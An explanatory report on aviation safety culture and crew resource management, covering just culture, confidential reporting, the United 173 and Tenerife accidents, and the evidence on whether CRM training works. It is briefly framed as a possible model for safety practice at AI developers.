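# Aviation safety management systems and crew resource management as models for AI developers

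## What aviation means by a safety culture

A safety culture is the shared habits and beliefs that determine how an organization's members treat risk in daily work. Airlines and their regulators have tried to build one since the 1970s, mainly through three practices. Crew resource management (CRM) trains crews to communicate, share work, challenge one another and catch errors. Confidential reporting lets pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers describe their own mistakes without revealing their names to anyone who could punish them. A safety management system (SMS) is a company's formal process for finding hazards, controlling them, checking the controls and assigning responsibility.

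These practices depend on one another. An SMS needs information, and some of the most useful information is known only to people with a reason to keep quiet about it, such as crews who skip a checklist when they are late. Reports achieve little unless a manager has a duty to act on them. CRM covers situations too urgent for a report or a manager to help, such as when a co-pilot sees the captain making a mistake and has to speak up at once.

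Interest in applying these practices to AI developers comes from their resemblance to aviation's early decades. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, the aviation professor Higgins argues that AI companies work on safety separately and mostly after something has gone wrong, as the first aircraft makers did. Airlines gradually moved away from that approach. In 1997 industry, labour and government organizations formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which decided early on that airlines would share safety data and not compete on safety. Higgins suggests a similar body for AI, with a report button in every AI product. The model is appealing because of aviation's accident record, so it matters how much these practices contributed to that record.

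### The accident record and its rival explanations

A passenger boarding a commercial flight had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying on it in 1968–1977 and a 1 in 13.7 million chance in 2018–2022, according to calculations by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (MIT News, *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*). The risk roughly halved every decade. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts fatal accidents per flight and reports one per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the fatal accident rate for large commercial jets was 60% lower in the last decade than in the one before.

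Single years are much less informative. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards, reported 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures for scheduled flights in 2025, down from 0.27 the year before. But deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash, Air India 171, killed 260 people. Boeing's summary and Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) exclude that crash from their 2025 totals because investigators have not yet settled its cause.

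Better machines account for a good part of the long decline. Airbus sorts jets into four generations and compares their accidents by type. Crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground fell by 87% between the second generation and the third, which brought electronic navigation displays and terrain warnings. Loss-of-control crashes fell by 91% between the third generation and the fourth, whose flight computers keep the aircraft within safe limits. Barnett also credits collision-avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents. More reliable engines also helped, as did simulators, in which crews can rehearse failures too dangerous to practise in the air.

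The Airbus comparison probably overstates the effect of aircraft technology somewhat. Airlines that can afford the newest jets can usually also afford better training, and Airbus itself built the aircraft that make 79% of fourth-generation flights. But there is also reason not to give culture too much credit, since Boeing dates a dramatic improvement in fatal accident rates to the first decade of jet travel, before CRM existed.

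The best argument that culture affects safety is that airlines with similar equipment have very different safety records. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, pointed out in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997) that airlines everywhere fly much the same aircraft with similarly trained crews, yet in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst airlines to 1 in 11 million on the best, a factor of 42. Reason attributed most of the gap to safety culture. He inferred this from the similarity of aircraft and training, but airlines also differ in their airports, weather, money and the quality of their national regulators. More recent figures have the same weakness. IATA finds 0.98 accidents per million flights among airlines on its safety-audit register and 2.55 among the rest, but careful airlines may be more likely to join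 the register.

Measuring culture directly can't settle how much it contributes to safety. Experts find organizational culture hard to define, as the National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024) explains, and staff surveys capture only its surface at one moment. It seems fair to treat culture as one cause among several, with an effect of unknown size.

### Reason's five components

Reason's larger aim was to show that a company can build a safety culture from ordinary components without first suffering a disaster. Many social scientists doubt this. They see culture as what an organization is, a product of everything its members believe, and think management cannot install it. Reason sided with the anthropologist Geert Hofstede, who held that nobody can change adults' values according to a plan, but that managers can change collective practices fairly predictably. The dispute matters to any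 industry trying to copy aviation, because practices are far easier to copy than beliefs.

The model has five components, and British Airways in the 1990s provides examples of most of them. In a *reporting culture*, people are prepared to report their errors and near misses. British Airways required flight crews to report any safety-related event, and the reporting rate more than tripled between 1990 and 1995.

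People file such reports only if they trust how the company will respond. A *just culture* aims to build that trust by making sure staff know that honest errors will not be punished and understand what conduct will be. British Airways' Flight Crew Order 608, for example, reserved discipline for the rare case in which an employee had taken a risk that no reasonably prudent colleague with the same training would have taken.

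In a *flexible culture*, control passes during an emergency to whoever knows most about the problem, and returns to the normal hierarchy afterwards. On an airliner, a captain might let a co-pilot who better understands the electrical system lead the diagnosis of a failure, then resume command for the landing.

An organization has a *learning culture* when it is willing and able to draw the right conclusions from safety information and to make large changes when they are needed. The British Airways safety department published a monthly bulletin that graded selected incidents from A (severe risk) to E (minimal) and listed the status of each: still under investigation, remedy found but not yet in place, or remedy in place and under observation. A pilot who had reported one of these incidents could see whether the airline had acted on it.

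The other four components together produce the fifth, an *informed culture*, in which the people who run the system know its current human, technical and organizational condition. Reason treats an informed culture as practically the same thing as a safety culture. Besides using reports, British Airways scanned the flight data recorder from each flight for events outside safe norms. Technical managers discussed the more serious events every month with representatives of the pilots' union. If someone needed to talk to the crew about an event, the union representative did so and kept the crew's names from management.

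The model is widely used, and the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* lists the FAA, NASA and Boeing among its users. The report also quotes ICAO's warning that an organization which meets every safety management requirement but lacks a positive safety culture is likely to underperform. The evidence that the model's components prevent accidents is weaker. Reason notes that reports in British Airways' severe and high-risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995, but these figures come from one airline that graded its own incidents, and there was no comparison group.

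### Why near misses matter

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Airlines study near misses because they have too few accidents to learn from. At IATA's worldwide average, an airline that makes half a million flights a year should expect a fatal accident about once in eleven years. If accidents occur at random, it has a 64% chance of going any five-year period without one, and an airline twice as dangerous still has a 41% chance. A manager can therefore learn very little from five years without a fatal accident about which of these airlines theirs resembles. Long quiet periods also make people less wary, and Reason thought that a steady supply of data on incidents and near misses was perhaps the only way to keep them wary.

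Investigators can learn almost as much from a near miss as from a crash, and the crew are alive to explain what happened. In 1975, an air traffic controller cleared a Boeing 747 flying into Nairobi to descend to 7,500 feet, saying "seven five zero zero". The co-pilot heard "five zero zero zero" and set the autopilot to level out at 5,000 feet, about 300 feet lower than the airfield. When the aircraft came out of the cloud, the crew saw the ground a little more than 200 feet below them, and the captain reacted quickly enough to prevent a crash.

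Collecting such accounts does not prevent accidents by itself. Reason cites a Swedish study, mainly of accidents to individual workers, in which a new incident-reporting scheme drew more suggestions from staff but did not significantly reduce accidents. The researchers then trained people to recognize and interpret critical incidents. Injuries became 56% less severe, but accidents were as frequent as before. These accidents differ a good deal from airliner crashes, but crashes are too rare for any one airline to study in the same way.

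### One error judged three ways

In a just culture, an organization does not punish honest errors, but it does punish recklessness and deliberate harm. The Nairobi descent and two invented variations on it can show how this rule works.

In the real event the co-pilot misheard a number. Reason recommends Neil Johnston's "substitution test": would another pilot with the same training probably have done the same in that situation? If so, blaming the co-pilot achieves nothing, and the airline would do better to ask why the two altitudes were easy to confuse and why nobody caught the mistake.

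Suppose the crew were running late and skipped a required cross-check that would have exposed the wrong altitude. They meant to skip the check, but not to endanger anyone. Reason would have the investigator examine the procedure first. If it was unworkable or unclear, the system induced the violation and the airline should fix the procedure. If it was sound and the crew knew it, they carry more of the blame.

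Suppose, finally, that the captain heard the instruction correctly, knew the height of the airfield, and went lower anyway to get beneath the cloud. The captain has consciously taken an unjustified risk and should expect punishment. In all three versions the aircraft ends up at the same height above the same ground. An airline that disciplined people according to outcomes would treat the three crews alike, leniently if they landed and harshly if they crashed.

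The hard cases resemble the skipped check. GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide that airlines, regulators and unions wrote together, separates negligence, which is failing to see a risk one should have seen, from recklessness, which is seeing the risk and taking it anyway. Under the policy presented in the guide as the basis of a just culture, negligent employees go unpunished. The British Airways order sounds similar but could be stricter, because what a "reasonably prudent" person would do is the usual legal test for negligence. The American Law Institute reasoned in 1962 that the prospect of punishment gives people an extra motive to take care, but a threat can hardly deter someone who does not know they are taking a risk.

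Some would punish far more errors. In a 1978 British case, *Alidair v. Taylor*, Lord Denning held that in certain highly skilled jobs a single lapse is enough to justify dismissal. Reason replied that every pilot makes a mistake eventually, so the principle would justify dismissing all of them. But Reason was equally opposed to a "no-blame" policy, since staff would not believe in an amnesty that also covered saboteurs and drunks. Reason (2000) considered it essential that everyone in the organization understand where the line between blameless and blameworthy acts lies. In a foreword to the GAIN guide, Reason estimated that around 10% of the acts that contribute to bad events are blameworthy. This is a rough impression from organizations that had begun drawing such lines, but if it is anywhere near right, most people have nothing to fear from reporting.

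### Who can punish whom

Whether a pilot believes that promise depends on who makes it and what other powers they have. Four public bodies matter most in the American cases.

| Body | What it does | Power to punish |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Writes US aviation rules, certifies aircraft, airlines and pilots, and runs air traffic control | Can fine, and can suspend a pilot's certificate |
| NTSB | Investigates US accidents and recommends changes | None, and it cannot order the changes |
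| ICAO | Sets standards with its 193 member states and audits how well each state oversees safety | None over pilots or airlines; national regulators enforce the rules |
| NASA | Runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the confidential US reporting system that the FAA funds | None over the people who report |

NASA receives pilots' confidential reports because it has no power over pilots. Reason advised that whoever receives such reports should have no legal or operational authority over the people who send them, and a pilot can tell NASA things that it would be unwise to tell the FAA. The FAA promises limited immunity, meaning that it will not impose a penalty for certain inadvertent violations that the pilot promptly reported. That promise does not bind the airline, which can still discipline or dismiss the pilot.

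## United Airlines 173 and the origins of crew resource management

Airlines began teaching CRM after several accidents in which crews lost aircraft that could still fly. The most cited is United Airlines Flight 173, which ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, on December 28, 1978, while its crew dealt with a landing gear fault.

### An hour of fuel

The aircraft was a four-engine DC-8 with 189 people aboard. The cockpit crew were the captain, the first officer (co-pilot) and a flight engineer, who looked after the fuel and other systems. As the crew lowered the landing gear on the way into Portland, a corroded joint came apart and the right main wheels fell freely into place. The crew felt a thump, the aircraft swung to the right, and only the nose wheel had a green light confirming that it was down. At 17:12 the captain told controllers that the flight would stay at 5,000 feet while the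 crew worked on the problem.

The fault was less serious than it seemed. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979), the fall had disabled a switch in the circuit for the cockpit lights, but mechanical indicators on the wings showed that the main wheels were down and locked. Under the flight manual, the captain could land in that condition. He radioed United's maintenance staff at about 17:40, and they confirmed that the crew had done everything possible. The NTSB believed that the flight could have landed safely within 30 to 40 minutes of the fault. The captain kept circling so that the flight attendants could prepare the passengers in case the gear collapsed. He didn't tell the attendants how much time they had, although the manual required it.

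Flight 173 had reached Portland with the fuel reserves required by regulations and by United. At low altitude with its wheels and flaps down, it burned about 220 pounds of fuel a minute, so it had enough for roughly an hour. The FAA's *Reported Fuel Time Line* (2022) compares the amounts of fuel the crew mentioned with amounts calculated from that rate. Dividing the calculated amounts by 220 gives the minutes of fuel left.

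| Time | Crew's figure (lb) | Calculated (lb) | Minutes left | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17:12 | none | 13,332 | 61 | The flight begins to circle |
| 17:40 | 7,000 | 7,073 | 32 | The captain tells United he will hold for another 15 or 20 minutes |
| 17:48 | 5,000 | 5,287 | 24 | The first officer asks the captain what the fuel shows |
| 17:56 | 4,000 | 3,531 | 16 | The first officer asks the flight engineer how much is left |
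| 18:02 | 3,000 | 2,325 | 11 | The flight engineer tells the captain there is "about three on the fuel" |
| 18:09 | 1,000 | 807 | 4 | The flight engineer reports one tank empty |

The clearest warning came at 17:50, when the captain asked the flight engineer what the aircraft would weigh in another fifteen minutes, assuming that 3,000 or 4,000 pounds of fuel would remain. "Not enough," the flight engineer replied. "Fifteen minutes is gonna – really run us low on fuel here." He was right, since fifteen minutes would use 3,300 pounds and leave about 1,700. But within half a minute he gave the captain a weight that assumed 3,000 pounds, and he did not press the objection. The captain then had him tell United's staff in Portland that they would land at about 18:05 with 4,000 pounds. At the rate they were burning fuel, they would have had to land by 17:55 to have that much left.

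Shortly after 18:01 the aircraft was about five nautical miles from the airport. A controller had just asked the crew to turn away from it, and the first officer had agreed. When the flight engineer gave the 3,000-pound figure a minute later, the captain said "Okay" and went on to discuss what they should do with the fuel pumps if the gear folded on landing. In the NTSB's view the accident became inevitable at about this point, because nobody suggested turning back. But five miles takes less than two minutes at the 170 knots they had chosen, and the crew still had more than ten minutes of fuel in which to line up with the runway and land.

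They spent most of the next four minutes discussing the gear's warning horn and the brakes. At 18:06 the captain said they would land in about five minutes, and almost at the same moment an engine began to fail. He asked why twice, and the first officer answered, "Fuel." By then they were 17 miles out. Each engine normally drew on its own set of tanks, so the first one stopped about six minutes before the calculated total reached zero. By 18:13 the others had failed or were failing, and about two minutes later the aircraft crashed in a wooded suburb six miles from the airport. Eight passengers, a flight attendant and the flight engineer died.

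### Why nobody stopped it

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and respond to what his crew told him about it. It added that the other two crew members had either not fully grasped how serious the situation was or not managed to convey their concern to him. Someone who sees a danger but doesn't convey it needs different training from someone who hasn't seen it.

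There is some evidence that the two junior crew members hesitated to challenge the captain. The authority gradient, which is the difference in standing between a senior and a junior crew member, was steep on this flight. The captain had 27,638 hours of flying time, while the first officer had 5,209 and had been a first officer on the DC-8 for only six months. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, a review of the accident, suggests that this gap may have made both juniors readier to rely on the captain's decisions and slower to question them. The first officer asked about the fuel three times before the engines began to fail, but never said that the answers worried him. The NTSB thought he first expressed a direct view at 18:08, when he said "Get this … on the ground."

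There is also evidence that the crew didn't understand their fuel state. After the first engine failed, the flight engineer said there had been 5,000 pounds of fuel "but we lost it", and he later remarked on how suddenly it had gone. Nobody had converted pounds into minutes, and apparently nobody had the job of watching the fuel. The new gauges United had fitted that May may have made the problem worse. The display for total fuel moved in steps of 1,000 pounds, or four and a half minutes of flying. The crew had to multiply its digits by 1,000 and those on the individual tank gauges by 100. The NTSB thought the captain and flight engineer might have confused the two multipliers near the end of the flight, but found no sign that they had done so earlier.

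Later accounts are more definite than the investigators were. A passage on CRM printed alongside the accident report in AVweb's *Close-Up* states that the first officer knew the aircraft was low on fuel and failed to express his concern convincingly. The recording can plausibly be read that way, but the NTSB left the question open. CRM came to include both assertiveness training and a rule that someone must keep calculating how many minutes of fuel remain. The training might have helped a first officer who knew fuel was low, while the rule would have been more useful to a flight engineer who believed there was plenty left.

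The NTSB called the United 173 accident an example of a recurring problem. In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were so occupied with a landing gear light that they let a working aircraft descend into the Florida Everglades, and 101 people died. After the United 173 accident, the NTSB recommended that the FAA urge airlines to train crews in "flightdeck resource management". Captains were to learn participative management, which meant drawing on their crew before deciding, and the other crew members were to learn assertiveness. The NTSB also asked the FAA to make sure that crews understood the new fuel gauges.

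### Tenerife, the simulator and the 1979 workshop

The other founding case is the collision of two Boeing 747s on a foggy runway at Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, on March 27, 1977. It killed 583 people and remains the deadliest accident in aviation. The captain of the KLM aircraft, one of the airline's senior instructors, began to take off without clearance while a Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway. His flight engineer had overheard a radio message and asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear. The captain answered emphatically that it was, and neither the engineer nor the co-pilot pressed the point. The engineer's question might have saved the crew, but he phrased it in a way that let the captain easily dismiss it. The KLM crew had only seconds to speak up, compared with most of an hour for the Portland crew.

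Accidents like these are poor evidence about crews in general, because nobody knows how other crews would have handled the same flight. Ruffell Smith, working with NASA, tested this in *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors* (1979), in which eighteen Boeing 747 crews flew the same simulated trip. The first leg, from Washington to New York, was routine. On the second leg, bound for London, an oil-pressure fault forced them to shut down an engine and decide where to land and how much fuel to dump. A hydraulic failure, bad weather and a cabin attendant's badly timed requests added to their workload.

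The number of errors varied greatly between crews, and the average was higher when the workload was heavier. The increase did not follow the rise in the pilots' heart rates, so that kind of stress doesn't seem to explain it. Errors were associated with measures of vigilance and with the number of days since a pilot's last flight. The most important finding for CRM was that the captains of the better crews shared out the tasks and information reached the right person in time, while many of the weaker crews' problems came from poor coordination rather than a lack of technical skill. Eighteen crews is a small sample, and the cause could partly run the other way, since a crew that has already made several mistakes has less time to talk. But the study showed that qualified crews flying the same aircraft through the same emergency could perform very differently.

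In 1979, NASA held a workshop for airlines and government officials, where researchers reported that the human errors behind most crashes were failures of communication, decision making and leadership. "In many cases, there was absolutely nothing wrong with the airplane," Cliff Lawson, a United training coordinator, recalled in NASA's *Airline Crew Training*. Yet until the late 1970s, crews practised almost nothing but the physical skills of flying. The workshop gave the new training its first name, cockpit resource management, and many of the airlines left intending to develop courses.

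### From "charm school" to error management

United started the first comprehensive American programme in 1981. It hired consultants who trained corporate managers, and modelled the course on the Managerial Grid of the psychologists Robert Blake and Jane Mouton. The grid classifies managers by their concern for people and for results. Pilots attended intensive seminars in which they diagnosed their own management style.

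*The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) describes five generations of CRM, beginning with courses like United's. These courses tried to make captains less authoritarian and junior crew members more assertive, but they taught general principles of leadership and didn't clearly define what a pilot should do in a cockpit. In one popular exercise, pilots ranked the supplies they would need to survive on the Moon. Most pilots accepted the training, but some denounced it as "charm school" or an attempt to manipulate their personalities. The criticism was partly fair, because a seminar on personal style gives a first officer little guidance on what to say when fuel is low.

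By 1986, when NASA held a second workshop, newer courses were focusing more on the work of flying. Delta's, for example, covered how a crew briefs, keeps track of its situation and breaks a chain of errors before it causes an accident. The emphasis had shifted from the individual pilot to the group, and "cockpit resource management" became "crew resource management". Pilots generally liked these courses better, though some still complained of "psycho-babble" such as "synergy". In the early 1990s airlines extended the training to flight attendants, dispatchers and mechanics, and added modules on automation and on the duties of new captains.

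In 1990 the FAA began a voluntary programme that gave airlines more freedom to design their own training if they provided CRM and full simulator flights for every crew and worked CRM into their technical instruction. Some airlines also wrote CRM behaviours into their checklists. CRM training later became mandatory in the United States.

Helmreich and colleagues thought that pilots had lost sight of the purpose of CRM. When researchers asked crews what CRM was, a typical answer was that it was training to make them work together better. This was true but omitted the goal of that teamwork, which was to reduce the number and severity of errors. Helmreich and colleagues therefore proposed teaching CRM as error management. Its premise is that every crew will make errors, and it gives crews three lines of defence: avoid the error, trap it before it takes effect, or mitigate its consequences.

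Their example is a crew that enters the wrong waypoint, a point on the route, into the flight computer. A careful briefing on the approach will probably prevent the mistake. If it doesn't, a second pilot can trap the error by checking the entry before the computer acts on it. If that fails too, a crew that keeps checking the aircraft's position can still notice that it is off course in time to avoid a crash. At Portland, a fixed time for starting the approach could have prevented the fuel shortage. The flight engineer nearly trapped the error at 17:50, when he noticed that the captain's fuel figures were wrong. Turning back at 18:02 would have mitigated it.

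This version also deals better with the "charm school" complaint. A captain who resents being told he has the wrong personality may still accept that he will sometimes misread a gauge. But the approach requires the airline to adopt something close to Reason's just culture. When Helmreich and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet tested whether it worked better than the old approaches. Airlines have since widened it into "threat and error management", which also covers hazards the crew didn't create, such as storms.

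### What crews learn now

Much of the training concerns ordinary habits, such as briefings. Before take-off and again before the approach, the crew discusses the plan, what might go wrong and who will do what, and the captain can say that he wants to hear about problems. On Flight 173, a useful briefing could have been one sentence saying that the approach would start at 17:45 whether or not the cabin was ready. The aircraft would then have had about 6,100 pounds of fuel, enough to land with roughly the 4,000 the captain intended, or to go around and try again if the first approach went wrong.

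Most airliners now carry two pilots, and CRM gives each a defined role. One flies, and the other monitors the flight path, the instruments and the first pilot's actions, and calls out any departure from the plan. The captain may take either role. When something breaks, the captain must also divide the extra work so that one person keeps flying while another deals with the fault. The NTSB made the same point after the Portland crash, where all three men in the cockpit became absorbed in the landing gear and the cabin. At 17:57, with about sixteen minutes of fuel left, the captain sent the flight engineer out of the cockpit to check on the passengers.

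Crews practise all this in line-oriented flight training, where they fly a complete trip in a simulator in real time and the instructor introduces an emergency that no one of them can handle alone. The psychologists Clayton Foushee and Robert Helmreich, whom NASA quotes, regarded these flights as a learning experience in which errors are usually made. A captain who ignores a warning, for example, can find out what the consequences would have been on a real flight. Afterwards the crew watch a video of the flight and discuss it with the instructor. Lawson thought this self-critique one of the most valuable parts of CRM, because pilots could see how their manner affected the rest of the crew.

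Crew resource management is not meant to abolish the authority gradient. Juniors keep quiet if the gradient is too steep, but if it is too shallow, it may be unclear who decides, and two pilots of similar standing can each assume that the other is handling the problem. According to NASA's summary of the course, captains should lead firmly while still encouraging subordinates to participate and offer criticism.

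### Challenging a captain about fuel

Many pilots learn to raise concerns in increasingly direct steps, so that a junior crew member can begin with a polite question and end with an unmistakable warning. A common version has four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. The crew of Flight 173 had a chance to use each one. The wording below is invented, but the times and fuel readings are real.

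At 17:48 the first officer asked what the fuel showed. The captain said "Five", meaning 5,000 pounds, and the first officer repeated it. The first officer could have probed further by asking how many minutes that fuel would last. At 220 pounds a minute, the answer was about 23, but nobody on the flight is recorded as working this out.

The flight engineer's remark at 17:50 was a warning, but "low on fuel" can mean many things to a captain who is thinking about the landing gear. A warning with numbers would have been harder to overlook, such as "Fifteen more minutes leaves us seventeen hundred pounds. That's less than eight minutes of flying."

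By 17:56 the fuel gauges read 4,000 pounds. The first officer had asked the flight engineer for the figure and could then have given the captain a full challenge, such as "Captain, I'm not comfortable with this. We have eighteen minutes of fuel at most. I suggest we start the approach now and let the cabin finish on the way in. Do you agree?" He would have got the captain's attention, stated his concern, given the fact behind it, proposed an action and asked for an answer. The captain later told investigators that the last of the cabin preparation could have been finished on the final approach, so he would have had little reason to refuse.

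At 18:02 the flight engineer said, "We got about three on the fuel and that's it." He may have meant it as an urgent warning, but it did not ask the captain to do anything. The last step asks for a specific action: "Captain, we must turn back to the airport now, or the engines will stop." The gauge reading of 3,000 pounds suggested nearly fourteen minutes of fuel, but the first engine stopped less than five minutes after he spoke.

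The captain still decides at every step. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation, and CRM does not change that rule. Airlines let another pilot take over from an incapacitated captain, and many treat a failure to answer two challenges as a sign of incapacitation. A captain who answers can accept the proposal, or reject it and explain why. The NTSB considered whether this captain was deliberately burning off fuel to reduce the risk of fire on landing, and found no evidence that he was. If he had been, the first question about the minutes remaining would have revealed the plan, and he could have kept circling while someone else counted down to the time to turn toward the airport.

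## Whether junior crew speak up and captains listen

A first officer who knows how to challenge a captain may still say nothing, and the captain may carry on even after hearing a challenge. Researchers have surveyed pilots' attitudes, observed their behaviour and studied accidents to test whether CRM training changes these habits. There is good evidence that the training changes attitudes and some evidence that it changes behaviour, but nobody has shown directly that it prevents accidents, which is its purpose.

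### What the training changes

Evaluators often sort the effects of a course into four levels: whether trainees liked it, what they learned, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organization gets better results. In *Does crew resource management training work?*, Salas and colleagues (2006) applied this scheme to 28 published accounts of CRM training in aviation, medicine, offshore oil and other fields. They observed that other dangerous industries were adopting CRM because of its reputation in aviation, although its effect even there was still unknown.

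The evidence had hardly changed twenty years later. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026) describes two large reviews, which found that trainees like CRM courses and report better attitudes and behaviour afterwards. Neither review could determine whether organizations became safer. The reviewers called for more rigorous evaluation, but few new studies seem to have followed.

The main attempt to quantify the effects of crew resource management training is a meta-analysis by O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008), *Crew resource management training effectiveness*. It found only sixteen evaluations good enough to include. Their pooled results showed large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge.

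Findings about crew behaviour depend heavily on where researchers measure it. Crews in a simulator know that an instructor is judging them, and Helmreich and colleagues pointed out that a crew can coordinate well during a test without doing so on ordinary flights. They preferred line audits, in which a trained observer rides in the cockpit on a normal flight and nothing the observer sees can count against the crew. These audits showed that CRM changed behaviour in the intended direction when airlines added simulator flights and regular refreshers to the classroom course. Crews may still behave better than usual when observed, but they have less incentive to do so than in a test.

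CRM courses on automation teach pilots to confirm each other's changes to the flight computer, and to fly by hand instead of reprogramming it when they are busy. The observers found that a significant percentage of pilots did neither consistently, even though they had been taught to.

Helmreich and colleagues also surveyed pilots several years after their first course and found that they accepted CRM's basic ideas less than before, even where the airline gave refresher training. They could only guess why. Managers might not have supported the training, the senior pilots who check other pilots might not have reinforced it, or courses broadened to include flight attendants and dispatchers might have become too vague. Every airline also had a few pilots who rejected CRM from the start, known to their colleagues as "cowboys" or, in Australia, "drongos". Remedial training did little for them.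 Even a few such pilots matter, because first officers most need to be able to challenge captains who despise CRM.

The courses in the older evaluations may also have been better than those many pilots now take. Pollitt and colleagues, who include serving captains and CRM trainers, describe complaints that airlines have reduced CRM to a "checkbox" exercise of recycled slides and solitary e-learning. Pilots seem unlikely to learn to interrupt a captain by clicking through slides alone. The position paper doesn't measure how common such courses are, but regulators allow scope for them. Official guidance lists many topics but prescribes little content, and regulators do not directly oversee the outside trainers whom smaller airlines hire.

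### Why accident rates cannot settle the matter

Helmreich and colleagues ruled out testing CRM by comparing the accident rates of trained and untrained crews, because accidents are so rare and training programmes so varied. A rough calculation supports the point about rarity. If CRM halved fatal accidents, and untrained crews had them at IATA's recent worldwide rate of one per 5.6 million flights, each group would have to make about 260 million flights for a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An airline with half a million flights a year would need more than 500 years to make enough flights for one group.

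No regulator could run such a trial now, because the law requires CRM training and no untrained airline crews remain for comparison. Comparing accident rates before and after CRM does not help much either, because terrain warnings and better flight computers arrived in the same decades. Incidents are more common than accidents, but pilots report many of them voluntarily, so a rise in reports after a CRM course could mean either more incidents or more candid pilots.

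Investigators can instead work backwards from accidents. GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, examined 169 accidents at the ten largest US airlines between 1983 and 1995. The pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of them, and in at least a third of those, about fifteen accidents, the pilots had not used CRM principles correctly. These figures give some idea of how often poor teamwork accompanies an accident, but not of how many accidents good teamwork prevented. Hindsight can also inflate them, because an investigator who knows how a flight ended will usually find something that a crew member should have said.

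### When the captain is flying

Captains and first officers normally take turns flying, so each is at the controls for about half of all flights. But NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covered 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators had cited the crew's actions, including United 173, and found that the captain was flying in 30 of them.

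Some of this has innocent explanations. Captains often keep the controls in bad weather, they steer the aircraft on the ground, and a few took over when the flight was already in trouble. The NTSB therefore set aside 22 accidents in which any of these might have applied. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If captains and first officers had been equally likely to be flying, the probability of the captain flying in at least 13 of the 15 would have been about 1 in 270.

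The NTSB did not draw a firm conclusion from so few cases, but it described how having the captain fly while the first officer monitors could be dangerous. A captain who is flying has less attention to spare for decisions. In NASA's 1979 simulator study, captains at the controls took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine than captains who were monitoring. A flying captain who changes the plan also has to abandon their own. The first officer, who has less experience and less authority, has to catch the captain's errors. Of the 32 first officers whose history investigators knew, 17 were in their first year in that job at the airline.

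The reviewers identified 302 errors in the 37 cases. Seventy of these were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's error, and they occurred in 31 of the cases. In 53 of the 70, the uncaught error was one that the NTSB had named as a cause of the accident, and in another 12 it was a contributing one.

Poor decisions, such as continuing an unstable approach, were especially likely to go unchallenged. They made up 22% of the errors a colleague could have caught but 40% of those that nobody caught. In 20 of the 28 unchallenged decisions, the mistake was a failure to act, which is hard to challenge because it doesn't happen at a particular moment. A first officer who sees the captain select the wrong radio frequency can say so at once, but one who thinks the captain should have abandoned the landing can keep waiting a few more seconds in case the captain is about to do it. Challenging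 a decision also comes closer to challenging the captain's authority than correcting a radio frequency does.

As with United 173, the NTSB could not tell from the records whether the other pilot had missed an error or had noticed it and let it pass, so these figures do not show that first officers were afraid to speak. The sample also leaves out every flight on which a challenge prevented an accident, so it can't be used to estimate what fraction of captains' errors first officers normally catch.

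The NTSB recommended making comprehensive CRM training compulsory. It also suggested that simulator instructors ask the flying pilot to make a deliberate mistake, so that the other pilot would have to notice it and object, because a first officer has nothing to challenge when the captain flies the session well.

### Crews who have flown together

Speaking up may also depend on how well two pilots know each other. The evidence comes from a study of how fatigue affects crews, *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3* (Foushee, Lauber and colleagues, 1986). Twenty volunteer crews flew a realistic simulated flight with an unexpected mechanical fault. Ten crews flew it within two to three hours of finishing three days of busy short-haul duty. The other ten had been off duty for at least three days.

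The crews coming off duty were significantly more tired, as expected, but an expert observer rated their performance significantly better. They also talked to each other more. The likely reason is that three days of duty had given them practice working as a team. According to the NTSB's later summary of the study, crews that had recently flown together performed significantly better and made fewer serious errors than crews that had not.

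The study included only 20 crews, and fatigue and familiarity were so closely tied that it can't provide a reliable estimate of the size of either effect. It also isn't evidence that fatigue is harmless. In the accidents the NTSB examined, pilots who had been awake longer than the median made more errors than the rest.

The accident figures fit the idea that new pairings are risky. Among the accidents for which the NTSB knew the crew's pairing history, 7 of 16 (44%) happened on the two pilots' first flight together. The NTSB estimated that such flights made up between 3% and 11% of the total at four airlines it sampled in 1993. Eleven of 15 accidents (73%) happened on a pair's first day together, while first days made up 7% and 30% of days at the two airlines that could supply figures. These gaps are large, although the comparison figures come from a single month, more than two years after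 the last of the accidents, and investigators might have been more likely to record a pairing that seemed relevant to them.

In US Air Force tanker simulators, crews who always flew together made more minor errors than newly formed crews (4.4 per mission against 2.6), with no difference in major errors. A large airline can't keep thousands of pilots in fixed pairs anyway, so it relies on standard procedures and briefings to let two strangers work together from the first minute. CRM is supposed to help with this.

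### How often people stay silent

*Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012) surveyed 1,751 pilots and flight attendants about occasions when they had felt they should speak up. Respondents said they had stayed silent on half of those occasions. Silence was most common among first officers and pursers (who lead the cabin crew), both of whom deal directly with the captain.

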